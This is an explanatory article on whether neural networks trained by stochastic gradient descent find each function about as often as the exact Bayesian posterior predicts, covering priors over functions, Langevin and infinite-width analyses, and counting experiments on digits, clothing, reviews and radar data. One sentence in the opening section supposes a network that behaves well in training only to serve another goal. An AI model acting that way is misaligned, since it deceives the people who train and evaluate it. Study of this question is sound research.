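# Experiments Comparing SGD-Trained Neural Networks with Exact Bayesian Posteriors

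## What does it mean for training to act like Bayesian sampling?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the 784 pixel values of a small picture of a handwritten digit, into an output, such as "odd" or "even", by repeated multiplying, adding and thresholding. Training searches for weights that give the right outputs on a set of examples. For large networks, many different solutions fit the examples equally well. One hypothesis is that training returns each solution about as often as predicted by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call this the "Bayesian sampling hypothesis" in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Researchers began testing it on very small networks in 2018 and were still publishing conflicting evidence, and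 attempts to reconcile it, in 2026.

Ordinary training begins with random initialisation, which draws every weight at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. The network's first answers are therefore no better than guesses. The training loss measures how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers it in small steps. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Variants such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, also count as SGD here.

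Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a modest network on 10,000 images of digits. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which implies about 1.85 million weights, or 185 per image. The examples cannot determine that many weights, so countless settings reach zero training loss (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*), and some of these do well on new inputs while others do badly. Training can easily reach the bad ones too. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks can fit a set of images perfectly even when the labels are random and can only be memorized.

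With correct labels, SGD regularly ends at parameter settings that do well on new inputs. SGD may be biased toward these settings, or they may be so common among the settings that fit the training data that almost any search would find one. Telling these explanations apart requires deciding what to count and then counting it.

### Functions, priors and posteriors

Different weights can make a network do exactly the same thing, so we should count functions rather than weights. A function here is what a network does, regardless of which weights it uses to do it. For example, take a toy network with two weights, w and b, that answers "yes" to an input x whenever w·x + b is positive, and let the only possible inputs be 1 and 2. There are infinitely many pairs (w, b), but the network can compute only four functions: yes to both inputs, no to both, yes only to 1, and yes only to 2. In *Deep Learning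 Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the rule that matches each setting of the weights to the function it produces the parameter-function map.

The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f. In the toy network, if w and b are drawn from the same bell curve, the two constant functions have a prior of about 45% each and the other two about 5% each. This preference for constant functions comes from geometry, not from a deliberate design choice. A random pair (w, b) points in a random direction in the plane. The directions that give "yes to both" fill a wedge of about 162 degrees, while those that give "yes to 1 only" fill a wedge of about 18 degrees.

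In larger networks the priors are far more uneven. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with two inner layers of 40 units and seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations and so allow 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can resolve, and the curve they fitted implies that the most common function is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest.

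Nobody can list a network's output for every possible picture, so Mingard and colleagues defined a function by its labels on a fixed test set. The set typically had 100 pictures with two possible labels each, which makes a function a string of 100 zeros and ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a network with enough weights could in principle produce any of them while still fitting the training set. Two networks that agree on those 100 pictures count as the same function, even if they label other pictures differently.

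Now bring in the training set, S. The likelihood P(S|f) in this set-up is all or nothing: 1 if f gives the right label to every training example, 0 if it gets even one wrong. Bayes' theorem then yields the posterior, the probability of f among random networks given that they fit S:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set, which is also the chance that a random network fits it. Every function that fits has a likelihood of 1, and P(S) is the same for all of them, so the training examples only rule out the functions that don't fit and leave the ratios between the probabilities of the rest as they were in the prior.

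The Bayesian posterior can be sampled without anyone holding or updating beliefs. One draws random weights, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The functions of the networks that are kept follow P_B(f|S) exactly. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, run this procedure under the name Guess and Check. As a baseline for how often a guess succeeds, they note that a function that labels at random has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of fitting n examples with two possible labels, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. Random networks may do better or worse than this, but the procedure is infeasible for 10,000 examples. For problems of that size, Mingard and colleagues instead approximated the finite network's posterior with a Gaussian process, which gives a formula for the posterior of an infinitely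 wide network.

The training probability, P_SGD(f|S), is the share of training runs from random initial weights that end at f. Mingard and colleagues estimated it by training a network this way between 10,000 and a million times. They stopped each run at the first epoch when the network labelled every training example correctly, and discarded runs that didn't get there within a set number of steps. They then recorded each remaining network's labels on the test images and counted how often each sequence of labels came up. These counts may depend on the batch size and stopping rule, which don't affect the posterior.

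The two probabilities could differ. Suppose rain falls on hilly country dotted with lakes, where each lake is the set of weights that compute one fitting function. The posterior probability of a function corresponds to its lake's share of the total water surface. The training probability corresponds to the lake's share of the rain, which depends on how much land drains into it. Mingard and colleagues make the same distinction with the terms "basin volume" and "basin of attraction". A wide lake may well have a wide catchment, but this isn't guaranteed.

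Training acts like Bayesian sampling if P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S), meaning that SGD trained on data S produces the function f about as often as sampling from the Bayesian posterior would. If this holds, then of two networks that fit the training data equally well, the one with the higher prior probability is the more likely result. One of the two may be deceptive, behaving well in training only because that serves some other goal. If SGD departs from the posterior, odds calculated from the prior alone can be off by the same factor.

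### Three functions and 10,000 runs

Suppose that exactly three functions, A, B and C, fit a training set, and that their priors are 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The priors add up to P(S) = 0.010101, so about one random network in 99 fits the examples. Dividing each prior by P(S) gives posteriors of about 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.0001. Suppose we then train 10,000 networks from random starts. The last two columns of the table show invented counts for two different scenarios.

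| Function | Prior | Posterior | Runs expected | Counts that match | Counts that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻² | 0.990 | 9,900 | 9,893 | 7,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099 | 99 | 106 | 2,400 |
| C | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 600 |

In the matching world, B turns up 106 times instead of 99, which is well within chance, since the count would typically vary by about ten either way across repeated batches of 10,000 runs. In the other world, B is 24 times as frequent as the posterior predicts and C is 600 times as frequent. The order still matches the posterior, with A first, B second and C third, and A's count is within a factor of 1.5 of its prediction. A researcher who reported only that the two sets of probabilities rise and fall together, or that the most common function was the expected one, would be correct in both worlds.

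What counts as "nearly equal" depends on the scale. Mingard and colleagues compare probabilities on a logarithmic scale and count agreement within a factor of ten as close, because the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. That standard is reasonable for explaining why trained networks do well on new inputs at all, but it is loose for estimating how often something rare will happen.

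Counting runs also gives little information about rare functions. Even if training followed the posterior perfectly, C would fail to appear in about 37% of such batches, so its absence would be poor evidence of anything. If C had a posterior of 10⁻⁹, 10,000 runs could show that training produces C far more often than that, but could not confirm that it produces C at that rate. The hypothesis can be properly tested only on functions that occur often.

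### Single runs, typical accuracy and averages

Counting how often training returns each function is the most detailed comparison available, but it soon takes too many runs to be practical. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, because the same string of labels has to come up repeatedly before its frequency can be estimated. Other experiments therefore use coarser measures, and the choice of measure matters.

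One coarser measure is the accuracy of a typical sample. Peleg and Hein compare the test accuracy of random networks that fit the training examples with that of trained networks. Pakman and colleagues do so for larger training sets. Among the weight settings with no training errors, they estimate how many there are at each level of test accuracy. A random network that fits the training set will almost always score at the level where this number peaks. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study the same comparison with mathematical proofs.

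Two distributions over functions can have similar average accuracy even when they assign very different probabilities to individual functions. Suppose A mislabels 2 of 100 test images, B mislabels 5 and C mislabels 10. Networks drawn from the posterior then average 97.97% accuracy, and those from the mismatched column of the table average 96.8%. Many experimenters would attribute a gap of little more than a point to tuning, yet the mismatched column's probability for C is off by a factor of 600. Even identical average accuracy would be weak evidence that the distributions match, because there are about 75 million ways to mislabel exactly five of 100 images, all of which give 95% accuracy.

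The other coarser measure is the average of many samples. In the Bayesian literature one does not usually pick a network from the posterior and trust it. One draws many, lets each give its probabilities for the possible labels, and takes the mean:

p(y|x, data) ≈ (1/M) × [p(y|x, w₁) + … + p(y|x, w_M)]

where w₁ to w_M are M settings of the weights sampled from the posterior, x is a new input and y a possible label. If A, B and C simply vote, with weights equal to their shares of the runs, then A wins on every picture in both worlds, with 99% of the votes in one and 70% in the other. The averaged labels are identical, although the distributions behind them are not.

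An average can also do better than any network in it. If three networks each mislabel a different ten pictures out of 100, each is 90% accurate, but a majority vote among them is always right. This makes it risky to compare an average of posterior samples with one trained network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior of a mid-sized image classifier by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that returns exact posterior samples if it runs for long enough. The averaged samples labelled 89.64% of the test images correctly, while a single SGD-trained network labelled 83.44% correctly. Part of that difference must come from averaging itself, because a deep ensemble, which averages 50 trained networks, reached 88.49%.

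The ensemble and the posterior average differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, but they chose the same label on only 91.52% of the images. Some of this disagreement is noise in the reference itself. When Izmailov and colleagues compared one of their three long sampling runs with the other two pooled, the agreement was 94.01%. The ensemble's agreement with the posterior average was lower than that, so the two predictors were not interchangeable despite their similar accuracy.

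Their posterior also differs from the all-or-nothing one defined above. A weight setting gains posterior probability in proportion to the probability it gives to the correct labels, so a network that predicts those labels less confidently counts for less. Experiments described as comparing SGD with "the posterior" may therefore use different posteriors.

If P_SGD and P_B were the same for every function, then accuracies and majority votes would agree on those test inputs too. No experiment has shown that they are the same for every function, since the counts cover only the functions that occur often, on small test sets. Inferences from accuracies or votes back to the probabilities of functions are weaker still. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) found that averaged posterior predictions did worse than SGD-trained networks on an image task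 and a film-review task, unless the posterior was sharpened by lowering its temperature. This result is about averages, so single training runs could still return each function about as often as the posterior predicts.

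## Should gradient descent be expected to sample the posterior?

The SGD update rule does not involve a posterior. Each step uses the loss on one batch and a step size, and the prior normally enters only through the random starting weights. If training still finds each function about as often as the posterior predicts, something must preserve the prior's influence throughout training. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the batch noise, the random starting weights and the enormous differences in size between basins.

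### Noise in the gradient

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random jolts. Let C(ω) be the loss summed over the whole training set, plus a penalty on weights that are improbable under the prior, so that the posterior density of the weights ω is proportional to e^(−C). This is the graded posterior, in which more confident correct answers count for more. The weights then follow

dω/dt = −dC/dω + η(t)

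where η is random noise of equal strength in every direction, with variance 2T per unit of time. T is the temperature.

Suppose many copies of a network with a single weight are distributed with density p over the weight's values. The slope of C moves copies downhill, producing a flow of −p × C′. The noise spreads them from denser regions to sparser ones, producing a flow of −T × p′. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel, which requires p′/p = −C′/T, so p ∝ e^(−C/T). At T = 1 this is the posterior, regardless of where the copies started.

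SGD has noise of its own, because a batch gives only an estimate of the full gradient. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out how strong it is. With learning rate ε, N training examples and batches of size B, the random part of one update has variance ε²(N/B − 1)F/N, where F describes how much the gradient varies from example to example. One update corresponds to a time of ε/N in the Langevin equation, and noise of strength gF acting for that long has variance εgF/N. Setting the two equal gives the noise scale:

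g = ε(N/B − 1) ≈ εN/B

If F were constant, with the same variance σ² in every direction, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at temperature gσ²/2. Smaller batches and larger learning rates would raise the temperature, and using the full training set at every step would reduce it to zero.

Smith and Le tested the formula by training small networks on digits and finding the batch size with the best test accuracy. That batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to N above about 20,000 examples. So g matters in SGD, but the result is weaker evidence that the trained weights follow e^(−C/T), since any process whose randomness depended on εN/B could show the same scaling.

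Real batch noise is larger in some directions than in others. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, analysed SGD with a constant learning rate ε and batch size B near the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the loss. In a direction where the average loss per example has curvature a and the gradient has variance v across examples, SGD fluctuates around the minimum with variance εv/(2Ba). With N training examples, the posterior variance in that direction is 1/(Na). The two are equal when ε = 2B/(Nv), which depends on v but not on a, so directions with different gradient variances need different learning rates.

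For D directions, Mandt and colleagues showed that the best single rate is

ε* = 2 × (B/N) × D/(v₁ + … + v_D)

where "best" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose there are two directions, with gradient variances 1 and 4. At the best single rate, SGD's variance is 0.4 times the posterior's in the first direction and 1.6 times in the second, so training is too cold one way and too hot the other. The mismatch has a pattern, too. Scherlis and Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that the noise is in practice stronger in steeply curved directions. If v were exactly proportional to a, SGD would spread equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrow where the loss is steep and wide where it is flat.

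Mandt and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, SGD draws exact posterior samples if the learning rate is replaced with a matrix proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. For a network with 1.85 million weights, like the digit classifier described earlier, this matrix would have about 3.4 trillion entries. Adagrad and similar methods divide each weight's step by a measure of the gradient's size, whereas the best weight-by-weight correction divides it by the gradient's variance, a squared quantity.

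Their result also covers only one bowl, while choosing between functions usually means choosing between bowls. As Smith and Le point out, Langevin dynamics in the long run visits each bowl in proportion to the posterior weight inside it, which is what a Bayesian account needs. But the time it takes to climb from one bowl into another typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier ΔC, roughly as e^(ΔC/T). Since C is a sum over examples, a barrier of just 0.01 per example on a training set of 10,000 has height 100. At T = 1, escaping then takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, times as long as settling into a bowl. Raising T to 10 cuts this factor to about 22,000, but the weights then follow the posterior at T = 10 instead of the exact one.

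Scherlis and Belrose accept that Langevin dynamics samples the posterior in principle, but only with "unrealistically long mixing times". The long-run distribution is an especially poor guide to the runs of Mingard and colleagues, who stopped training at the first epoch without errors. They themselves warn that such analogies may hold only on prohibitively long time-scales.

### Leaving the sampling to the random start

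Gradient descent can produce posterior samples even without noise. Mingard and colleagues credit Matthews and colleagues with showing in 2017 that, in linear regression, gradient descent from a Gaussian random start ends at an exact posterior sample. In this approach, called "sample-then-optimise", the random start is a draw from the prior, and training changes only what the data determine.

Suppose a model has two weights, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single observation, w₁ + w₂ = 1. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Its slope is the same for both weights, so gradient descent always moves them by equal amounts. If the weights start at (0.8, −0.6), their sum is 0.2, so gradient descent adds 0.4 to each and stops at (1.2, −0.2). The difference w₁ − w₂ stays at 1.4 throughout training.

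Over many runs, the sum always ends at 1 and the difference keeps its starting distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The posterior is the same, because the sum and the difference are independent under this prior, so learning that the sum is 1 gives no information about the difference. The end points of training are therefore exact posterior samples.

This depends on the step sizes matching the prior. If w₂ has a prior variance of 4 and everything else stays the same, gradient descent still leaves the difference unchanged, with mean 0 and variance 5. But a large sum is now evidence that w₂ is large, so the posterior for the difference has mean −0.6 and variance 3.2. To recover exact samples, the learning rate for w₂ must be four times that for w₁, to match their prior variances.

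Noisy measurements require another change. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) describes a version in which each run also trains on targets with its own random noise added and is penalized for moving away from its random draw from the prior. Ordinary training includes neither the added noise nor this penalty.

The two-weight run also continued until it fitted the observation perfectly. Stopping partway breaks the match with the posterior, as Scherlis and Belrose show with a quadratic loss. Suppose the loss is centred on zero, with curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in the other, and the starting weights have variance 1 in each direction. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, a weight in a direction with curvature h shrinks by a factor e^(−ht) in time t, so its variance across runs is e^(−2ht).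 At time 1 the variance is 0.135 in the first direction and 0.00034 in the second.

A posterior can match the first of these. If the loss is weighted by a factor β, the posterior variance in a direction with curvature h is 1/(1 + βh), which equals 0.135 for the first direction when β is about 6.4. In the second direction, the same posterior has variance 0.038, about 110 times that of the trained weights. The mismatch grows with longer training. At time 2, with β reset to match the first direction again, the ratio is about 41,000. This happens because gradient flow shrinks the variance in steep directions exponentially, while the posterior variance falls only roughly in inverse proportion to βh.

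The two distributions match at every time along directions with no curvature, such as w₁ − w₂, because neither process changes them. They differ along directions that affect the training loss, but this difference is within a single bowl, where networks may behave almost identically. Scherlis and Belrose therefore give up the claim that training samples the posterior at small scales, but keep a weaker claim about the total probability of whole basins.

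### Infinitely wide networks

Real networks are not linear in their weights, but very wide ones are nearly linear during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the weights need to change less to fit the data as the layers widen. In the infinite-width limit, the network's output is its starting output plus a weighted sum of the weight changes. We can therefore write down what Bayesian inference and gradient descent each do, and compare them.

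Two kernels do the work. A kernel is a function that gives a number for each pair of inputs. K(x, x′) is the covariance between a random network's outputs at x and x′. It defines the Gaussian process that describes exact Bayesian inference. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), measures how much a training step on x′ also moves the output at x, and it describes gradient descent. With a squared loss and a single training example x′ whose target is y, the average predictions at a new input x are:

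Bayesian posterior: y × K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′)

Gradient descent run to the end: y × Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′)

A small example shows that these differ. The network is infinitely wide, with no biases and one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output max(0, z) for input z. The inputs x and x′ have equal length and are at right angles, and the outputs of random networks are scaled to have variance 1. Then K(x, x′) = 1/π, about 0.318, and K(x′, x′) = 1. The last layer contributes the same amounts to Θ. The first layer adds 1 to Θ(x′, x′) and nothing to Θ(x, x′), because its contribution is proportional to the inputs' dot product.

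If the target is 1, the average output at x is therefore 0.318 under the Bayesian posterior and 0.159 across trained networks, with variances of about 0.90 and 0.92. If outputs are classified by sign, about 63% of posterior samples give x the same label as the training example, compared with 57% of trained networks. This gap is modest and applies to a single input, but more width would not remove it, because the network is already infinitely wide.

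Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent draws exact posterior samples if it trains only the last layer and leaves the others at their random starting values, in which case Θ equals K. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the same result with the last layer's learning rates set equal to its prior variances, the condition that also worked for the two-weight model. Lee and colleagues conclude that when all layers train, the end points are in general not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

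Mingard and colleagues instead write that the linear description of wide networks can be used to prove that gradient descent samples the posterior by sample-then-optimise. That would hold if the random starting function had covariance Θ, the kernel that governs training, but in an ordinary network it has covariance K. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, corrected this mismatch by adding an untrained random function to each network. The modified networks do sample a posterior, but for a different prior from the one ordinary random networks define. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) still states that the unmodified ensemble has no Bayesian posterior interpretation, so Lee and colleagues' result stands on this point.

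It is harder to settle how much this matters for finite networks. In both infinite limits, the similarity between two inputs is fixed before training begins. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 digit images for 131,072 steps and found that the relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as one over the square root of the width. The inner layers' weights and both kernels changed even less. A network in this regime learns to predict labels from its random features but does not learn new features.

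Finite networks can learn features. Their inner layers change during training, so two pictures the starting network treated as unrelated may end up with similar internal representations. The tangent kernel then changes too, and the formula for gradient descent with a fixed Θ no longer holds. The Gaussian process also fails, because conditioning a finite network on the training data makes some settings of its inner layers more probable than others. Exact Bayesian inference therefore learns features as well, which a fixed K leaves out. As a result, we can't use the difference between K and Θ to determine how far a finite network's training departs from its own posterior, and the departure could be larger or smaller than that difference suggests.

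Lee and colleagues found that the linear description closely predicted the training of some practical networks, including a wide residual network, an image classifier whose layers add their output to their input. Mingard and colleagues point to other comparisons in which the two kernels reached similar test accuracy. That supports using the infinite limit to explain why trained networks generalise at all, but it is much weaker evidence for the probability the limit assigns to any particular function.

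### Basins of very different sizes

The remaining argument doesn't require gradient descent to sample the posterior exactly. Mingard and colleagues reason that if basin volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the sets of starting points that lead to those basins should differ in size by roughly as much, whatever the details of the optimiser. Training would then very probably reach a vastly larger basin more often than a smaller one.

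Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that makes the argument easier to examine. For two regions of weights A and B, both with low training loss,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, and volume is the probability that a random network starts there. The density ratio is P per unit of volume in A divided by P per unit of volume in B. Exact Bayesian sampling would make the second term zero for regions with equal loss. The basin heuristic requires only that the first term be larger than the second.

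If the volumes are 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ and the density ratio is at most 1,000 either way, the odds lie between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ to one, so the function with the larger volume is always more likely. If the volumes are 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²¹, the same density ratio can reverse the order. The heuristic therefore supports broad claims that simple functions are more likely than very complicated ones, but it is little help in comparing two functions of similar volume.

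Even the broad claim depends on the distortion being small compared with the differences in basin volume, which is not guaranteed. Basin volumes vary so much because they are products over a great many directions, and the distortions from uneven noise and early stopping multiply in the same way. A systematic bias of 1% in each of 10,000 directions produces a factor of about 10⁴³. The biases might largely cancel between two basins, but the heuristic cannot be used to determine whether they do.

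Mingard and colleagues draw some support from evolutionary biology, where a similar pattern is called "arrival of the frequent". In models of how RNA molecules evolve their folded shapes, evolution finds shapes roughly in proportion to how often random sequences produce them, long before it reaches a steady state. This process resembles short training runs more closely than Langevin dynamics does, but it is still only an analogy.

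The heuristic makes a testable prediction that if the basins are closer in size, other influences should matter more and the agreement between training and the posterior should weaken. Mingard and colleagues produced such a case by randomising 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less lopsided, and found a much weaker correlation between the two sets of probabilities.

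## Do small networks find each function as often as the posterior predicts?

There are theoretical reasons to expect both a rough match and systematic departures, so answering the question requires counting how often training finds each function. Ard Louis's group at the University of Oxford trained the same networks many thousands of times and recorded the function each run found. They began in 2018 with a network of a few thousand weights, moved on to image and text classifiers in 2020, and returned to very small networks in work published in 2025.

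### Why random networks favour simple functions

In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues used the network with seven yes/no inputs described earlier. Each of its functions is a string of 128 zeros and ones, one for each possible input, and they wanted to know whether the strings that random networks produce most often are also the simplest. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string, but no procedure can compute it in general. They instead used Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression. Its algorithm reads the string from one end and cuts it into "words", starting a new word each time it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times seven (the base-2 logarithm of 128). A constant function has complexity 7 by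 definition. A function with complexity 28 averages four words, and one with complexity 84 averages twelve.

They drew 100 million random weight settings and plotted how often each function appeared against its complexity. Every function with a high frequency was simple, and the highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Algorithmic information theory predicts a ceiling of this shape:

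P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The upper bound comes from listing all the functions a network can compute, from the most probable to the least. A function with probability 1/1,000 must be among the first thousand, because the probabilities add up to one. Given a description of the network, the function's position in the list is therefore enough to specify it, and that takes about ten bits. So a function without a short description can't be probable. The length of the network's description is the same for every function and is included in b.

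The ceiling limits how common complex functions can be, but it allows a simple function to be rare. It doesn't require any bias either, since, as Mingard and colleagues point out, a network that computed every function equally often would also satisfy it. The strong bias of ordinary networks is an empirical finding, which Valle Pérez and colleagues checked beyond the Boolean case. They sampled 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network, a type that scans an image with small filters, and recorded the labels it gave to 1,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The probability of a labelling had a close negative correlation with a second measure of complexity, the share of images whose label a small change in the pixels would flip.

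If training follows the posterior, this preference carries over unchanged to trained networks, because the training examples only rule functions out. When the examples come from a simple rule, training should then mostly find simple functions that fit them.

### The first comparison with training

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested that condition on the Boolean network. They picked a target function of complexity 84 at random and trained on 118 of the 128 inputs. That leaves ten inputs free, so 1,024 functions fit each training set. For each function, they averaged over many training sets both the share of training runs that ended at it and its posterior probability under the Gaussian-process approximation.

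Plain SGD failed to reach zero training error on this task, so the experimenters used Adam and an SGD variant they named advSGD, which fills each batch mainly with examples the network has recently got wrong. Both found functions with probabilities close to the posterior on a logarithmic plot, with some scatter. However, the agreement depended on the spread of the random weights chosen for the Gaussian process. The probabilities matched well with a spread of 10, but the correlation was significantly worse with a spread of 1. Being able to adjust the prior in this way makes a match easier to obtain.

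Their other evidence was indirect. A theorem from learning theory, the PAC-Bayes bound, limits the expected test error ε of a learner that samples the posterior exactly:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where m is the number of training examples and the bound holds for all but a fraction δ of training sets. The easier it is for a random network to fit the data, the larger P(S) is and the lower the guaranteed error. For a network with one hidden layer trained on 10,000 digits, the bound was 16.9% and the actual error of SGD-trained networks was 3.1%. Working backwards, a bound of 16.9% implies that P(S) is roughly 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. That is a hopeless chance for anyone guessing weights, but guessing the labels with coin flips would succeed only about once in 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts. Random networks thus favour the true labels by some 2,200 orders of magnitude.

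The bounds rose and fell with the real errors across three image datasets, and also as the researchers randomised more of the labels. We would expect this if SGD sampled the posterior, but the bounds were five times higher than the errors, so the results are also consistent with SGD doing something quite different.

An appendix to the same paper gives the first sign that SGD may diverge from the posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of the weights after SGD training was about ten times smaller than they had assumed in the Gaussian process. When they used the measured variance in the calculation, the bounds rose above 50%, which is worse than chance. One explanation they offered is that SGD lands in wide, flat regions of the weight space more often than the volume of those regions predicts, which gives it a stronger bias toward good solutions than random sampling has.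 They also noted that the variance of trained weights depends on the shape of the region that fits the data, so it doesn't directly measure the prior that best describes SGD. A real departure from the posterior and a poor choice of prior explain the result about equally well.

### A million runs on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues moved to real data in 2020 and published the final version of this work in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. They used the procedure and digit classifier described at the start, with "even" and "odd" as the two labels.

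The researchers estimated the posterior in two ways, the first more reliable than the second. In the first, the training loss was the squared distance between the network's output and a target of +1 or −1. The Gaussian process posterior then has an exact formula, so they sampled from it directly, used the sign of each output as its label, and counted functions as they had for trained networks. In the second, the loss was cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, and the posterior has no exact formula. They used expectation propagation, which replaces an intractable distribution with a Gaussian one, to estimate P(f) and P(S), then divided P(f) by P(S). They did this only for functions that training had already found.

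The main result compares a million SGD runs with a million posterior samples, using squared error. The same few tens of functions, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible, made up 90% of the probability in both samples. Most of the common functions had training and posterior probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior probability and 97.70% of the training probability. Networks drawn from the posterior made 1.61 errors per 100 test images on average, and trained networks made 1.88.

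Agreement within a factor of ten should be judged against the roughly five orders of magnitude that the comparison covers. In a sample of a million, with functions that appear fewer than ten times moved to the edge of the plot, it covers probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ upwards. Mingard and colleagues stress that the average probability of a function that fits the training set is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, which makes the agreement look extraordinarily close. But that average covers all 2¹⁰⁰ functions, and nearly all of those are far too improbable to appear in any sample. It is more impressive that two such different procedures find the same few tens of functions.

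The 913 matches are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that a few of the 100 test images cause most of the errors, and that networks get each image wrong almost independently of the others. Suppose networks mislabel one hard image in 40% of runs and another in 10%. If the errors are independent, these two rates determine the probabilities of four functions: 0.54 (both right), 0.36 (only the first wrong), 0.06 (only the second wrong) and 0.04 (both wrong). In the same way, ten error rates would determine the probabilities of 1,024 functions. The products of single-image error rates did closely predict the frequencies of whole functions, both for posterior samples and for SGD. The 913 matches therefore mostly show that random networks which fit the training set and trained networks mislabel the same images at about the same rates.

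The two samples also differ slightly in what they miss. If two equally large samples came from the same distribution, the functions missing from each should hold about the same share of the other's probability. Here, the functions that a million training runs never found held 0.04% of the posterior probability, while the functions missing from a million posterior samples held 2.30% of the training probability, or about 23,000 runs. This gap matters for rare outcomes. SGD found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but it also reached functions with low posterior probability slightly more often than the posterior predicts.

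Some of this could come from the stopping rule. For squared error, Mingard and colleagues set the Gaussian process's noise variance to 0.002, so posterior samples must come within about 0.045 of the targets +1 and −1. Training used a looser condition, stopping at the first epoch in which every output had the correct sign. However, when they trained with the optimiser Adagrad for 64 epochs past that point, they found a similar correlation, with an average error of 1.53%.

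### Clothes, film reviews and radar signals

The same group repeated the comparison with other data and other kinds of network. They split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, into two groups, with shirts, coats and bags in one and trousers, dresses and shoes in the other. Results from fully connected and convolutional networks trained with Adam both correlated strongly with the posterior. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the best common function both in training and in the posterior, so the two still matched after the architecture changed. With squared error and max-pooling, the same function had a probability of more than 99% under both SGD and the posterior, which made that version of the test too easy to show much.

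For text, they trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence word by word, to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 45,000 reviews for training and 50 for testing. The last task used the Ionosphere data, a small set of radar measurements with 34 features each, with 301 for training and 50 for testing. The table gives the squared-error results, where both the SGD and posterior estimates come from sampling, along with results for the digits and for a noisy version of the digits, which the next part covers. "Shared" functions are those that appeared both in training and among the posterior samples.

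| Task | Optimiser | Mean error, training | Mean error, posterior | Posterior probability on shared functions | Training probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Film reviews | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| Radar signals | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 20% of labels randomised | SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

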